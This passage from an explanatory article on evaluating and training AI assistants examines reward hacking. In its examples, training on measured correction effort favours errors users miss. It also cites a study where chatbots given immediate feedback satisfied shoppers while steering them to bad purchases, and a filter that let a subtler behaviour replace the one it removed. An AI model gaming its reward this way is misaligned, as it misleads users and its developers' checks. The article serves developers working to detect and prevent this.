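| Later harm | 42.0 min | 124.0 min |
| **Full cost** | **111.6 min** | **181.4 min** |

Training reduced measured correction effort by 18% but increased the total of that effort and the harm from unnoticed errors by 63%. The new version makes slightly fewer errors, 170 instead of 180, but users notice far fewer of them. The old version is better if an unnoticed error does harm equivalent to more than about 9 seconds of correction effort.

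Reporting precision and recall beside measured effort would reveal the problem, because precision rose from 88% to 95% while recall fell from 93% to 86%. Reporting F1 would not, because both versions score 0.90. Precision and recall are easy to report once someone has checked a sample against the transcripts, but developers also need the catch rates to see which errors users catch.

### Charging for missed errors

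An audit can add the missing harm to the training objective. Careful reviewers check a random sample of finished lists, and the developer adds a charge for each error they find:

charge = later harm ÷ (share of lists audited × auditors' catch rate)

If an unnoticed error does 60 seconds of harm, and auditors check 5% of the lists and catch 80% of the errors in them, the charge for each error they catch is 60 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8), or 1,500 seconds. This charge also covers the errors the audit misses, so on average the total charged is close to the total harm.

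In the example above, auditing 5 of the 100 lists would uncover about two errors from the old version and five from the new one, too few for a reliable comparison. With 1,000 lists from each version, auditors would check 50 per version and find about 17 errors from the old one and 50 from the new one. At ten minutes a list, that takes a little over 8 hours per version. Choosing the old version saves about 12 hours in total for every 1,000 lists, so the audit saves more time than it takes if the choice affects a few thousand lists.

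The penalty depends on an estimate of harm, which may be badly wrong. The average catch rate also hides differences between errors. If auditors catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, the assistant's expected penalty for subtle errors remains low, and training will favour them.

A quality floor avoids the need to quantify harm. For instance, a company might refuse to release any version with recall below 90%, whatever its measured effort, which would rule out the new version in the example. But the assistant gets no credit for exceeding the floor, so training may push its recall down to just above 90%. A floor on average recall can also hide the loss of a small category, and a separate floor for each category needs more auditing.

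### Waiting for the outcome

Some errors become obvious later, for example when a client asks for a quote that nobody prepared. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feedback given after the outcome trains a better assistant. Its chatbots advised shoppers on products with hidden features. One chatbot received feedback straight after the conversation, and the other received it after a simulation of what would happen next, such as the shopper discovering that a television lacked the 8K resolution they needed. An AI model supplied the feedback in both cases.

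The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Utility was −1 if someone bought a product that didn't meet their requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Immediate feedback | Feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
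| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied at first, although one chatbot gave much worse advice. An evaluation that ended with the conversation would have shown no meaningful difference.

For action items, the software could ask the team two weeks later whether anyone had missed a task or done an unnecessary one. The answers would arrive too late for training that updates a model every few hours. A missed task may also be the fault of a colleague who read the list and forgot. The team would never notice some errors, such as a promise that both sides forget. Simulated outcomes arrive faster, but a simulation can include only the consequences its model can predict.

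### Keeping some checks out of training

Because the answer key played no part in training, Zhou could use it to see that the judge's approval had become meaningless. For an assistant, the equivalent is a set of meetings with carefully checked lists, kept out of both the training program and the reward model. If measured effort falls but the score on this set doesn't improve, the developer has a reason to investigate before releasing the new version.

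Keeping the set separate means giving up some of the best training data, so developers may be tempted to add the check to the reward. Williams and colleagues did this with their filter, which removed the behaviour it could detect, but a less obvious one replaced it. A filter may still be worth using, but developers then need a different check to find what it misses.

A private test also becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose among dozens of versions, since the winner may have scored highest only because it happened to suit the meetings in the set. Replacing some of the meetings every few months slows this down, but requires people to go through new transcripts line by line.
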